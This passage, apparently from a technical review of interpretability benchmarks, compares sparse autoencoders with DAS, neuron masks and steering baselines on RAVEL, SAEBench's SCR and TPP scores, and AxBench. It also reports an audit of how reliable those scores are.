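| Country, Gemma-2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Language, Gemma-2 2B | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
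| Continent, Llama-3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 8B | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS had the best score in every row. Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE latents were no better than neurons, and on RAVEL the latents averaged 1 to 4 points lower than neurons across layers. Part of this small deficit may be noise. Muratore and Mathis note that the benchmark's figures come from single runs, and when they repeated one of their own experiments on it three times, the results varied by about 0.9 points in either direction. The treatment of the error term may explain some of the rest. Mueller and colleagues added the base prompt's reconstruction error back in, which often lowered scores by about 2 points in SAEBench's tests. At the best layer, the latents scored a point higher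 than neurons for continent and language in Gemma.

The deficit was larger on the two question-answering tasks, where latents trailed neurons by 6 to 14 points in Gemma and Llama. In one of these tasks, for example, DAS averaged 95% at locating the correct answer's letter in Gemma, compared with 84% for neurons and 73% for latents. Every method failed on two-digit addition in Gemma, and even DAS reached only 54% in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for carrying the one, or may represent it non-linearly.

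These results concern SAEs trained to reconstruct their input, so they give no direct evidence about end-to-end or nested dictionaries. They still suggest a simple test, in which a dictionary trained with a new objective should beat a mask on plain neurons before anyone concludes that the objective finds better units.

### Methods that score higher than DAS

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition built on the same benchmark. One team entered this part, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the other through only a tanh function, which maps each value to between −1 and 1. On RAVEL with Llama-3.1 8B, the tanh version averaged 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, 9 to 12 points above DAS. The version with the neural network did about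 the same. Gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller, and on addition the tanh version scored a point below DAS.

The network is used only during training, so the improvement may mean that ordinary DAS often fails to find the best subspace. It may also mean that the added flexibility let training create an effect the model does not normally produce. Arad and colleagues warn that sufficiently expressive non-linear methods can find almost any variable, including ones absent from the model, and call for more controls.

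DAS also depends on the experimenter choosing the right token. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second neural network that takes a description such as "the country of a city", selects the tokens to intervene on and adapts a 128-dimensional subspace to the attribute. On RAVEL with Llama3-8B, separate networks for each entity type averaged 84.7%, against 76.0% for multi-task DAS at a fixed token. A single network for all entity types scored 80.7%. For cities, the cause score rose from 55.8% to 70.8% and the isolate score from 77.9% to 93.9%. HyperDAS used about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS for one pass through the training data for a city's country.

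On three-token city names, the best version of HyperDAS usually reads the attribute from the last token of the source name but writes it to the second-last token of the base name. If a concept has one location, the two positions should match. A symmetric version that enforces this scored 76.9% overall, barely above multi-task DAS. Most of the drop was on verbs. On cities, the symmetric version did slightly better than the asymmetric one, so the gain there does not depend on reading and writing at different positions.

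*From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduces MFA, which describes activations through the local geometry of different regions of the space. With a mask trained in the same way as for SAEs, MFA beat principal components and SAEs by 3 to 16 points on the benchmark's RAVEL task, and beat neurons in five of six cases. A decomposition learned without labels can therefore beat neurons on this task, even though SAEs score poorly. Muratore and Mathis (2026) tested their method on the benchmark using subspaces of the same size as those of DAS, with a random subspace of that size as a lower baseline.

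### What the reference measures

Mueller and colleagues describe DAS as a "skyline" for methods that learn without supervision. Its score estimates how well one can control an attribute by exchanging a linear subspace of a particular activation. If DAS reaches 85% and a dictionary 72%, the activation contains separable information that the dictionary's latents do not capture well. If both are at chance, the task is of little use for judging the dictionary. This happened for addition in Gemma, where DAS averaged 31% and the latents 32%. The estimate can be too low, as the shared task suggests, because training may miss a better subspace. A dictionary could also score higher than DAS, because its encoder is non-linear and can respond to an input in ways that a fixed subspace cannot.

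The comparison between DAS and sparse dictionaries is uneven because DAS trains on the same kind of label that the test later scores. In Llama2-7B, DAS fits 128 directions of 4,096 entries to those labels, or 524,288 numbers, whereas a mask on the 16,384-latent SAE has one number per latent. DAS also needs a new subspace for every attribute and cannot find unlabelled attributes, whereas finding them is a main reason to train dictionaries. Testing on unseen entities and templates guards against memorised answers but does not make the training equal. This matters little when comparing two dictionaries, because the same reference applies to both. A mask on neurons is the fairer baseline for judging dictionaries against simpler methods, because it uses the same labels and selection procedure as the mask on SAE latents.

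A harder problem is that DAS may find a subspace the model does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Paris and −1 for Tokyo, but later layers ignore it. The second affects later layers but is 0 for both cities. Replacing the whole Paris activation, (1, 0), with Tokyo's, (−1, 0), has no effect on the output. Swapping only the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) turns Paris into (0, −1). The output can now change, because the second coordinate has a value that neither city produces. Training on the output would favour this diagonal direction even though the model never uses it to look up a country.

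A subspace swap that has more effect than a whole-activation swap is a warning sign of this. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines such results on CausalGym, a benchmark that measures the size of an intervention's effect on linguistic tasks. At every published model size, the median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times the score from swapping the whole activation. CausalGym attributes much of this advantage to training on the model's outputs, so it also reports selectivity, which subtracts the score on a control task with arbitrary labels. DAS was more selective than the whole-activation swap at only two of nine model sizes, with median ratios from 0.52 to 1.70 across the nine.

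Inflated effects are less of a problem for RAVEL because it counts correct answers, so pushing the model further towards "Japan" does not raise the score once it already outputs "Japan". Its isolate score also penalises subspaces that disturb other attributes. Neither safeguard rules out the diagonal direction in the example, which could transfer to unseen cities as long as the ignored coordinate still distinguishes them.

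Sun and colleagues tried to limit the problem by restricting what their network could do. They hid the attribute named in the base prompt, since otherwise the network could learn to intervene only when the question concerned the target attribute. They also forced it to match tokens one to one at test time. This second restriction mattered because one network, trained with too strong a penalty on overlapping token matches, reached about 94% by blending many activations but failed completely under one-to-one matching.

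Such checks reduce the risk but don't settle whether a DAS subspace is part of the model's ordinary computation. Scoring dictionaries only requires that DAS show how much control a linear swap can achieve. A dictionary may fall short of DAS partly because its latents stay closer to the values the model normally produces.

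## How SAEBench scores concept removal, and how reliable its scores are

RAVEL tests a dictionary by swapping one value for another. In two other SAEBench tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the experimenter only deletes latents. Both are quick to run, and papers proposing new dictionaries often report them. In 2026 David Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, audited the suite and advised researchers to stop using SCR and TPP.

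### The dictionaries in the suite

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs: basic L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, p-annealing and a nested version of BatchTopK. They trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640), on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. The full suite contains over 200 dictionaries.

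Every dictionary was trained on the same 500 million tokens, in the same order and with the same learning rate. Two dictionaries with equal width and L0 should therefore differ only in design and random initialization. Wider dictionaries took more computation to train but were trained on no more text, so some may have been further from fully trained.

### Spurious correlation removal

SCR automates an earlier method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects latents and deletes those that have nothing to do with a classifier's task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a ranking formula, and SAEBench uses that version. The standard example uses short biographies labelled with profession and gender:

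1. The experimenter builds a biased training set containing only male professors and female nurses, then trains a linear probe on the model's activations to tell the two groups apart. Profession and gender coincide perfectly in this set, so the probe can rely on either.
2. The experimenter tests the probe on a balanced set with all four combinations. Its accuracy at identifying the profession is A_base.
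3. A second probe, with weights p, learns to predict gender alone. Each latent i receives the score (dᵢ · p) × (mean fᵢ on one gender − mean fᵢ on the other), where dᵢ is its decoder direction and fᵢ its activation.
4. The experimenter sets the k latents with the largest absolute scores to zero on every biography.
5. The biased probe from step 1, with its weights unchanged, classifies the edited activations. Its new accuracy at identifying the profession is A_abl.

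The final score is

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. A score of 1 means that deleting the latents removed the whole effect of the bias, and 0 means that it achieved nothing.

The ranking formula multiplies dᵢ · p, which measures how strongly a latent's direction moves the gender probe, by the difference in the latent's average activation between women's and men's biographies. If dᵢ · p is 0.5 and the latent averages 3 on women's biographies and 1 on men's, its score is 1. A latent that averages 6 on both sets of biographies scores zero, however well its direction matches the probe.

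On Pythia-70M, the biased probe correctly identified profession for 72% of the balanced set and gender for 77%. These figures can add up to at most 150%, because the two cues conflict for half of the balanced set (female professors and male nurses), where the probe can be right about only one. With the best dictionary, deleting gender latents raised profession accuracy to 91% and lowered gender accuracy to 52%, about chance. If a probe trained directly on profession reached 95%, the SCR score would be (0.91 − 0.72) / (0.95 − 0.72), or 0.83.

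On Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure produced a probe that relied mainly on profession (86%, against 64% for gender). The experimenters therefore reversed the roles and deleted profession latents, which raised accuracy on gender to 83%. Which cue the probe learns depends on the language model and on training settings such as the batch size. With a large batch on Gemma, accuracy on gender was below 55%, which left almost nothing for a dictionary to improve. An SCR score therefore depends partly on the probe, as well as on the dictionary. SAEBench averages the score over eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted cue, and four are pairs of Amazon product categories, with the review's sentiment as the unwanted cue.

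### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that the experimenter can force to coincide. TPP works with any set of classes, and SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories. The experimenter trains one probe per class to separate it from a random mix of the others, and records each probe's accuracy A_j. For each class i, the formula above ranks the latents, this time by signed score, so that only latents that push towards the class qualify. The experimenter deletes the top k and measures every probe again. Writing A_ij for the accuracy of probe j after the deletion of class i's latents:

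TPP = average of (A_j − A_ij) for i = j, minus average of (A_j − A_ij) for i ≠ j

The first average is the damage to the intended probe, and the second is the damage to the other probes. The SAEBench paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but its published scores are positive for good dictionaries.

If deleting the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 65% and that of the other four probes by 2 points on average, the contribution to TPP is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. Deleting latents that affect no probe, or that damage all of them equally, contributes 0. If each probe is tested on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, one that starts at 95% can lose only 45 points before it reaches chance, so a perfect dictionary would score about 0.45.

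Karvonen and colleagues computed both scores for k from 5 to 500 and used k = 20 in their main results because a person could realistically inspect 20 latents. The trends between designs were similar for k from 5 to 50, but not at 500.

### Why deletion is the harder test

If a dictionary spreads "female" evenly over 40 latents, deleting 20 removes only half of the signal, and a probe may still classify most biographies correctly. Swapping or steering can succeed without finding all 40, because strongly changing a few latents can outweigh the rest. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard deletion as a stronger test of completeness, meaning whether a small group of latents holds the whole concept. SAEBench makes this test even harder by adding the reconstruction error back, so any part of the concept that the dictionary failed to capture remains after any deletion.

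Deletion is the weaker test in another respect, because SCR and TPP use only stored activations and linear probes and never run the language model on the edited activation. A high score shows that a probe can no longer detect the concept, but not that the model would behave differently without it. On a consumer graphics card, SCR takes about 6 minutes per dictionary and TPP about 2, compared with 45 for RAVEL.

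The ranking formula can also select latents that people cannot interpret. The 2024 experiments included an optional filter in which a second language model discarded latents unrelated to the concept. Scores with and without the filter correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, and SAEBench dropped the filter to save money. Without it, an untrained dictionary with random weights did fairly well on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the dictionary's density, since about 9,000 latents were active on each token, while the activation had only 2,304 entries. In SAEBench, TPP also favoured dictionaries with an L0 above 400, well outside the range in which researchers usually find latents interpretable. SAEs trained on a Pythia-1B model with random weights outscored SAEs trained on the real Pythia-1B. SAEBench cautions that these two sets of scores are hard to compare because probes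 on the random model start from a lower accuracy.

### Scoring the same dictionary five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin first measured how much a score changes when the dictionary stays the same. He ran each evaluation five times on one public JumpReLU SAE, a 65,000-latent dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and changed only the random seed of the evaluation. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he computed the smallest reliable difference between two dictionaries that an experimenter has scored once each:

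smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from only five runs. If two dictionaries were equally good, a single comparison would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
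| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL isolate | 0.736 | 0.018 | about 0.07 |
| SCR, k = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, k = 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | about 0.03 |
| SCR, k = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, k = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | about 0.06 |
| TPP, k = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, k = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The three approximate values are calculated from the formula and the rounded standard deviations. Chanin published the rest. His RAVEL figures are consistent with the original names of the scores, since 0.706 is the average of 0.676 and 0.736.

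The cause and isolate scores vary almost twenty times as much between runs as their average does, which can happen only if runs with higher cause scores have lower isolate scores. The mask training probably selects more latents in some runs than in others. A dictionary that gains 0.05 on cause alone may therefore be no better overall.

At k = 20, the setting SAEBench highlights, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the score itself, so one dictionary would need more than twice another's TPP score for a single comparison to reliably distinguish them.

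These thresholds depend on the dictionary. On a 16,000-latent SAE from the same collection, the standard deviation (s) of the RAVEL disentangle score was 0.003, which raises the smallest reliable difference to about 0.012. For SCR at k = 500, s was 0.037, which gives a threshold of about 0.15. Averaging several evaluation runs lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives 2.27 s for three runs per dictionary and 1.46 s for five, although his paper states 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which do not follow from the formula. For TPP at k = 50, five runs would lower the threshold from 0.083 to about 0.03.

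Chanin also checked whether the scores fall for a broken dictionary by shuffling the decoder directions of the 16,000-latent SAE, so that each latent contributed the wrong direction. The RAVEL disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR at k = 10 fell from 0.208 to about zero. TPP at k = 10 fell from 0.046 to 0.004, which he counts as a pass. But the standard deviations were 0.029 and 0.008 over three runs each, so the gap falls slightly short of his own standard of reliability.

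### Scores during training

A measure of quality should generally rise as a dictionary trains. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SCR and TPP rose on average over 200 million tokens, with SCR reaching 85% of its final value in the first 20 million. Chanin's first panel had four dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, one BatchTopK and one nested at an L0 of 50 and one of each at 100. He trained them for 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as SAEBench, and scored them at 28 checkpoints.

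After the first 100 million tokens, TPP rose at k of 10 or less and fell at k of 50 or more. At k = 500, it fell for all four dictionaries, by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens. SCR also fell at k = 500, but at k = 10 it fell only for the two BatchTopK dictionaries, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, and not for the nested ones. At these rates, the SCR gap between the nested and BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 50 would widen by about 0.07 over a billion tokens, more than twice the smallest reliable difference. Training length can therefore affect this comparison as much as the objectives do.

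Chanin treats the decline as a fault in the scores, but it could also be real. Latents may become more specialised as training continues, as they do in wider dictionaries, so ten latents would capture less of a concept than they did earlier in training. This explanation is weaker at k = 500, where the deleted set should be large enough to include many specialised latents for a concept.

To find which scores distinguish these four dictionaries, Chanin divided each score's spread across them by its fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 2 or more indicates a fairly stable difference. The ratio for reconstruction error was 14.2. The SCR ratio was 3.5 to 3.9 for k up to 20 but 1.5 for k of 50 or more. The TPP ratio was 3.0 to 3.9 at k of 50 and 100, and 1.1 to 1.6 at k of 5, 10 and 500. The ratio for RAVEL's disentangle score was 2.6, while the ratios for its cause and isolate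 scores were at or below 1. SCR with few deleted latents thus separates nested from BatchTopK dictionaries quite well. However, Chanin trained only one dictionary per variant in this panel, so it cannot show how much of a gap would remain after retraining.

### Four nested variants and three training seeds

The second panel addressed this problem by comparing dictionaries that differed less. Chanin trained four variants of the nested design that differed only in how many prefixes, from one to four, each training step used in addition to the full dictionary. He trained each variant from three random seeds for 300 million tokens and scored each run at several checkpoints. He then split the variance of each score into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

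| Score | Between variants | Between seeds | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| SCR, k = 20 | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| SCR, k = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| RAVEL isolate | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| TPP, k = 20 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| RAVEL cause | 2% | 17% | 81% |

In simulations with pure noise, the share between variants exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20%: four measures of reconstruction and related properties, two scores from a test of how well a few latents can classify text, and RAVEL disentangle. No version of SCR or TPP did. For SCR at k = 10, TPP at k = 10 and 20, and RAVEL cause, each training seed produced a different best variant. This alone proves little, because it would happen by chance 38% of the time if four variants were equal.

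Even the RAVEL disentangle score is only modest evidence that one variant is better than another. Retraining the same variant from another seed changed the score about as much as switching variants. Two different variants ranked first across the three seeds, and the average correlation between the seeds' rankings was only 0.20. The 0.004 threshold doesn't include this noise because it describes repeated scoring of one dictionary, while most published comparisons involve separately trained dictionaries.

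For scores that rise steadily during training, the checkpoint share includes real improvement as well as noise, so the share between variants is somewhat too low. These variants are also more alike than most pairs of training objectives. The panel therefore shows that the suite cannot reliably rank small changes to one design, but the suite may still be able to tell families apart.

### Synthetic activations with known features

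A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Checking this requires knowing which features a dictionary should find, and nobody knows that for a real language model, so Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Many of the directions form trees in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. He trained 35 dictionaries with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs and seven L0 levels. For each dictionary, he matched decoder directions to true directions and took the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the rank correlation between this average and each benchmark score.

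| Score | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, features the dictionary had room for | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features beyond its capacity | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

SCR correlates moderately well with a dictionary's known quality at k = 10, but the correlation is −0.31 at k = 50 and stays negative at k = 100 and 500. Even at k = 10, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than a perfect dictionary built from the true directions and exact activation values.

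The last row of the table is a control that uses features the dictionaries had too few latents to learn. TPP scores on these features should not reflect dictionary quality, yet they tracked it better than TPP scores on features the dictionaries could learn. TPP scores on the learnable features correlated negatively, at every k in the table, with a second measure of quality based on whether each latent fires at the right times.

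The result at k = 500 may be harsher than it would be for real dictionaries. Deleting 500 latents removes 12% of a 4,096-latent dictionary but less than 1% of one with 65,000. In a small dictionary that separates concepts well, deleting that many may also remove the concept that the probe needs. The correlation for SCR at k = 10 was unstable. It ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 on three altered versions of the synthetic data, though each figure comes from only five trained dictionaries and one seed. On a slightly larger set that included deliberately damaged dictionaries, increasing the probe's batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.54.

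This comparison omits RAVEL because RAVEL requires a language model that answers questions about cities and laureates, and synthetic activations don't come from a language model. The evidence for RAVEL's disentangle score is that the score is repeatable, rises throughout training and collapses when the decoder is scrambled, but this does not establish that a dictionary with a higher score has found more of the model's real features.

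### How far the criticism reaches

Chanin recommends reporting RAVEL's disentangle score and avoiding SCR, TPP and RAVEL's separate cause and isolate scores. His SAEBench coauthors do not appear to have published a reply. The 2025 SAEBench paper conceded that some scores were noisy because they cover few concepts, but said SCR clearly separated designs, with nested dictionaries ahead by 30 to 40%. Chanin's first panel partly supports this, because SCR did separate those designs when few latents were deleted (small k). His pipeline reproduced SAEBench's published scores for the 16,000-latent SAE to within 0.012, except for SCR at k = 500, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain his results. The case against TPP is stronger than the case against SCR, because TPP fails at the small k that SAEBench highlights as well as at the large k that the paper had already set aside.

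The audit's training runs covered only one layer of one language model and used three seeds, the minimum for separating the sources of variance.

### How large a gap has to be

For RAVEL disentangle, the published threshold of 0.004 is too low for comparing training objectives. Scoring noise alone reaches 0.012 on the narrower SAE, and leaving out the error term can change the score by about 0.02. Differences between training seeds add more variation, which Chanin reports only as a share of variance. A sensible rule is to disregard gaps below about 0.02 and to count somewhat larger ones only if they recur across L0 values or training seeds. For cause and isolate scores, the gap should be at least about 0.075 each, and a gain in one counts only if the other has not fallen by as much.

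For dictionaries trained on the same number of tokens, SCR scores at k = 10 or 20 have to differ by 0.03 to 0.04 to tell the dictionaries apart, and SCR scores at k of 50 or more are not worth comparing. TPP scores at k = 20 have to differ by 0.06 to 0.08, which is more than most dictionaries in the audit scored at that setting.

These figures apply to one pair of dictionaries scored once. SAEBench compares designs at six L0 values and recommends judging a design by the whole range. If one design leads by a similar margin at all six, averaging the gaps reduces the noise by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, provided the errors are independent. The SCR threshold at k = 20 would then fall from 0.03 to about 0.013. The errors may not be fully independent, because all six comparisons use the same concepts and the same few datasets.

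Repeating the training is also cheap. In the discussion of the launch post by Karvonen and colleagues, Adam Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on 200 million tokens costs about $1. Scoring takes more computing time, and repeated scoring at many checkpoints took up most of the computing time in Chanin's audit. Retraining each design from three seeds and scoring only the finished dictionaries would avoid much of that computation.

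## How steering is scored, and the difference-of-means baseline

RAVEL has a correct answer for every prompt, and the concept-removal tests measure the accuracy of a classifier. Steering produces free text, so its score depends on a judgment of whether the text expresses the concept and still makes sense. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the judge and compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler ways of finding a direction. The SAEs did badly. Two later papers reached much higher scores by choosing latents more carefully, but they also changed other parts of the test.

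### Concepts and training examples

AxBench takes its concepts from the dictionaries it tests. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, publishes a short description of each latent in many of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Language models wrote most of these descriptions. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions per layer, from layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Typical descriptions are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context". About two thirds concern ordinary text, and the rest concern code or mathematics.

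Supervised methods also need examples, so each concept comes with 144 short training texts. Half are GPT-4o-mini's answers to instructions, written to include the concept. The other half are Gemma's answers to unrelated instructions and are the same for every concept. Producing the examples for one concept costs less than a cent.

### Three ratings and their harmonic mean

For each concept, the model answers 10 instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of everyday requests, while the experimenter steers it. Answers run to at most 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

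- *Concept* (C) measures how well the answer incorporates the concept.
- *Instruction* (I) measures how closely the answer relates to the request.
- *Fluency* (F) measures how natural the text is.

The score of an answer is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
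| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The second row scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The last row scores 0 because a single zero makes the whole score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.33. A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, and so does a string of words about the concept that isn't readable English.

Wu and colleagues adopted three separate ratings after finding that the judge overlooked a missing concept when given a single combined prompt. The instruction rating measures only whether the answer is on topic, so a wrong answer can still get a 2. In one of their examples, an SAE latent steers Gemma toward "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" while it explains natural selection, which Gemma describes as a successful event with enthusiastic participants. The judge gave this 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for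 fluency, for an overall score of 1.2.

Every nonzero score is at least 1, so if a method averages 0.165, at least 83% of its answers scored zero.

### Choosing the steering strength

The experimenter must choose how far to push the activation, because too small a push leaves the text unchanged and too large a push ruins it. In AxBench the strength is a steering factor multiplied by the largest activation on record for the concept, which for SAE latents comes from Neuronpedia. Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors for every concept and method. They chose the factor that scored best on five of the ten instructions and reported its score on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning have no steering factor.

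Raising the factor always lowered the instruction rating. In the earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell, so the best factor is a compromise that varies by concept. With only five answers per factor, the choice is also noisy.

A response scores above zero only if none of the factors is zero, so a method cannot do well by leaving the model alone. Unsteered models still score above zero on average, because some concepts, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", turn up in ordinary answers. A poor steering direction can therefore score lower than no steering. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), unsteered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models scored between 0.159 and 0.169 on 50 AxBench concepts. The experimental setup differs from that of the original benchmark, so these figures are only a rough guide to unsteered scores there.

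### The difference-of-means direction

The simplest supervised direction needs no training. The experimenter runs the model on the example texts, records the activation of every token at the chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

w = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it)

After scaling w to length 1, the experimenter steers by replacing each activation h with h + αw, where α is the strength.

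Suppose in the two-entry example used earlier, activations average (1, 3) on texts about France and (−2, −1) on other texts. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so w = (0.6, 0.8). This equals the decoder direction of the France latent.

The method works this well only if the two sets of texts differ in nothing but the concept. If the French texts also mention cities more often, their average might shift by 2 along the city direction, to (−0.6, 4.2). The difference becomes (1.4, 5.2), and w becomes (0.26, 0.97). Adding 5w would also push the activation by about 1.9 along the city direction.

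AxBench's examples could have this problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it. The difference of means may therefore include a difference in writing style. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 at telling the two kinds of text apart, where 0.5 is chance. Wu and colleagues attribute this score to statistical biases in generated text.

### Adding a decoder direction and clamping a latent

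Wu and colleagues steered with SAEs in the same way, replacing h with h + αdᵢ, where dᵢ is the decoder direction of the latent whose description names the concept. Both dᵢ and the difference-of-means vector have length 1 and are added to h, so the comparison is between their directions. Steering does not use the encoder.

Another common method, clamping, does use the encoder. The experimenter sets the latent to a fixed value c, leaves the other latents alone, decodes, and adds the reconstruction error term back. The result simplifies to

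h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

where fᵢ is the latent's value before the change. Adding pushes every token by the same amount, while clamping pushes a token less if the latent is already active. In the earlier example, the France latent is 3.0 on "Paris", whose activation is (0, 4). Adding 5 times the France direction gives (3, 8), while clamping the latent to 5 gives (1.2, 5.6). On "Tokyo", where the latent is 0, both methods give (−1, 4).

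Across the four sites, clamping averaged 0.088 and adding averaged 0.165, a surprisingly large gap given that the two operations are identical on every token where the latent is off. Very small clamping values also changed the text in much the same way as very large ones, which Wu and colleagues call odd and do not explain. Clamping's low score may therefore be partly due to how they implemented it. Measuring the latent's maximum activation differently made little difference to adding, which then averaged 0.152.

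### Scores by model and layer

The table gives the average steering score, out of 2, for seven methods. The last column shows how well each method detects the concept in text, measured as the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
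| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen by examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

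For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction from the labelled examples. The direction is trained so that adding it to the activations makes the concept texts more probable, while a sparsity penalty keeps the direction from responding to most tokens.

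ReFT-r1 is the most useful method to compare a dictionary against because it also adds one vector at one layer. It serves as a reference here much as DAS does on RAVEL. ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high as the SAE latents, so most of the SAE's shortfall comes from its choice of vector rather than from the limits of adding a vector. ReFT-r1's lower score at layer 31 suggests that a single vector achieves less there.

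The difference of means beat the SAE at all four sites, by 0.12 and 0.13 at the earlier layer of each model but only 0.03 and 0.02 at the later one. In the larger model, it won 64% of the concept-by-concept comparisons at layer 20 and 52% at layer 31. The SAE average of 0.165 is close to the rough floor for an unsteered model, so these latents may have done almost nothing useful on average.

Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, the smaller model, with SAEs trained on the base version, because no others were available. This mismatch put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

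All the SAEs in the table are JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, trained to reconstruct residual-stream activations. The table compares this one kind of dictionary with methods that use no dictionary. AxBench tested no end-to-end dictionaries, transcoders or nested dictionaries, so its table cannot be used to rank training objectives.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

AxBench's results show that a direction can be good for detecting a concept but bad for producing it. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method, yet it steered worse than the SAE. Wu and colleagues tried choosing SAE latents by how well they separated the example texts, instead of by their Neuronpedia descriptions. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so many descriptions were evidently poor guides to what activates a latent, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

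The encoder determines when a latent fires, while the separate decoder direction determines its effect on the model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) bases two scores on this distinction. Both start with the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token predictions. The result shows which 20 tokens the direction most directly promotes.

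The *input score* is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list of 20. A high score means the latent fires on the same words it appears to promote.

The *output score* measures what happens when an experimenter amplifies the latent. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and the experimenter increases the latent by 10 times the largest activation on that prompt. For the highest-ranked token among the 20, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is

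P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without it

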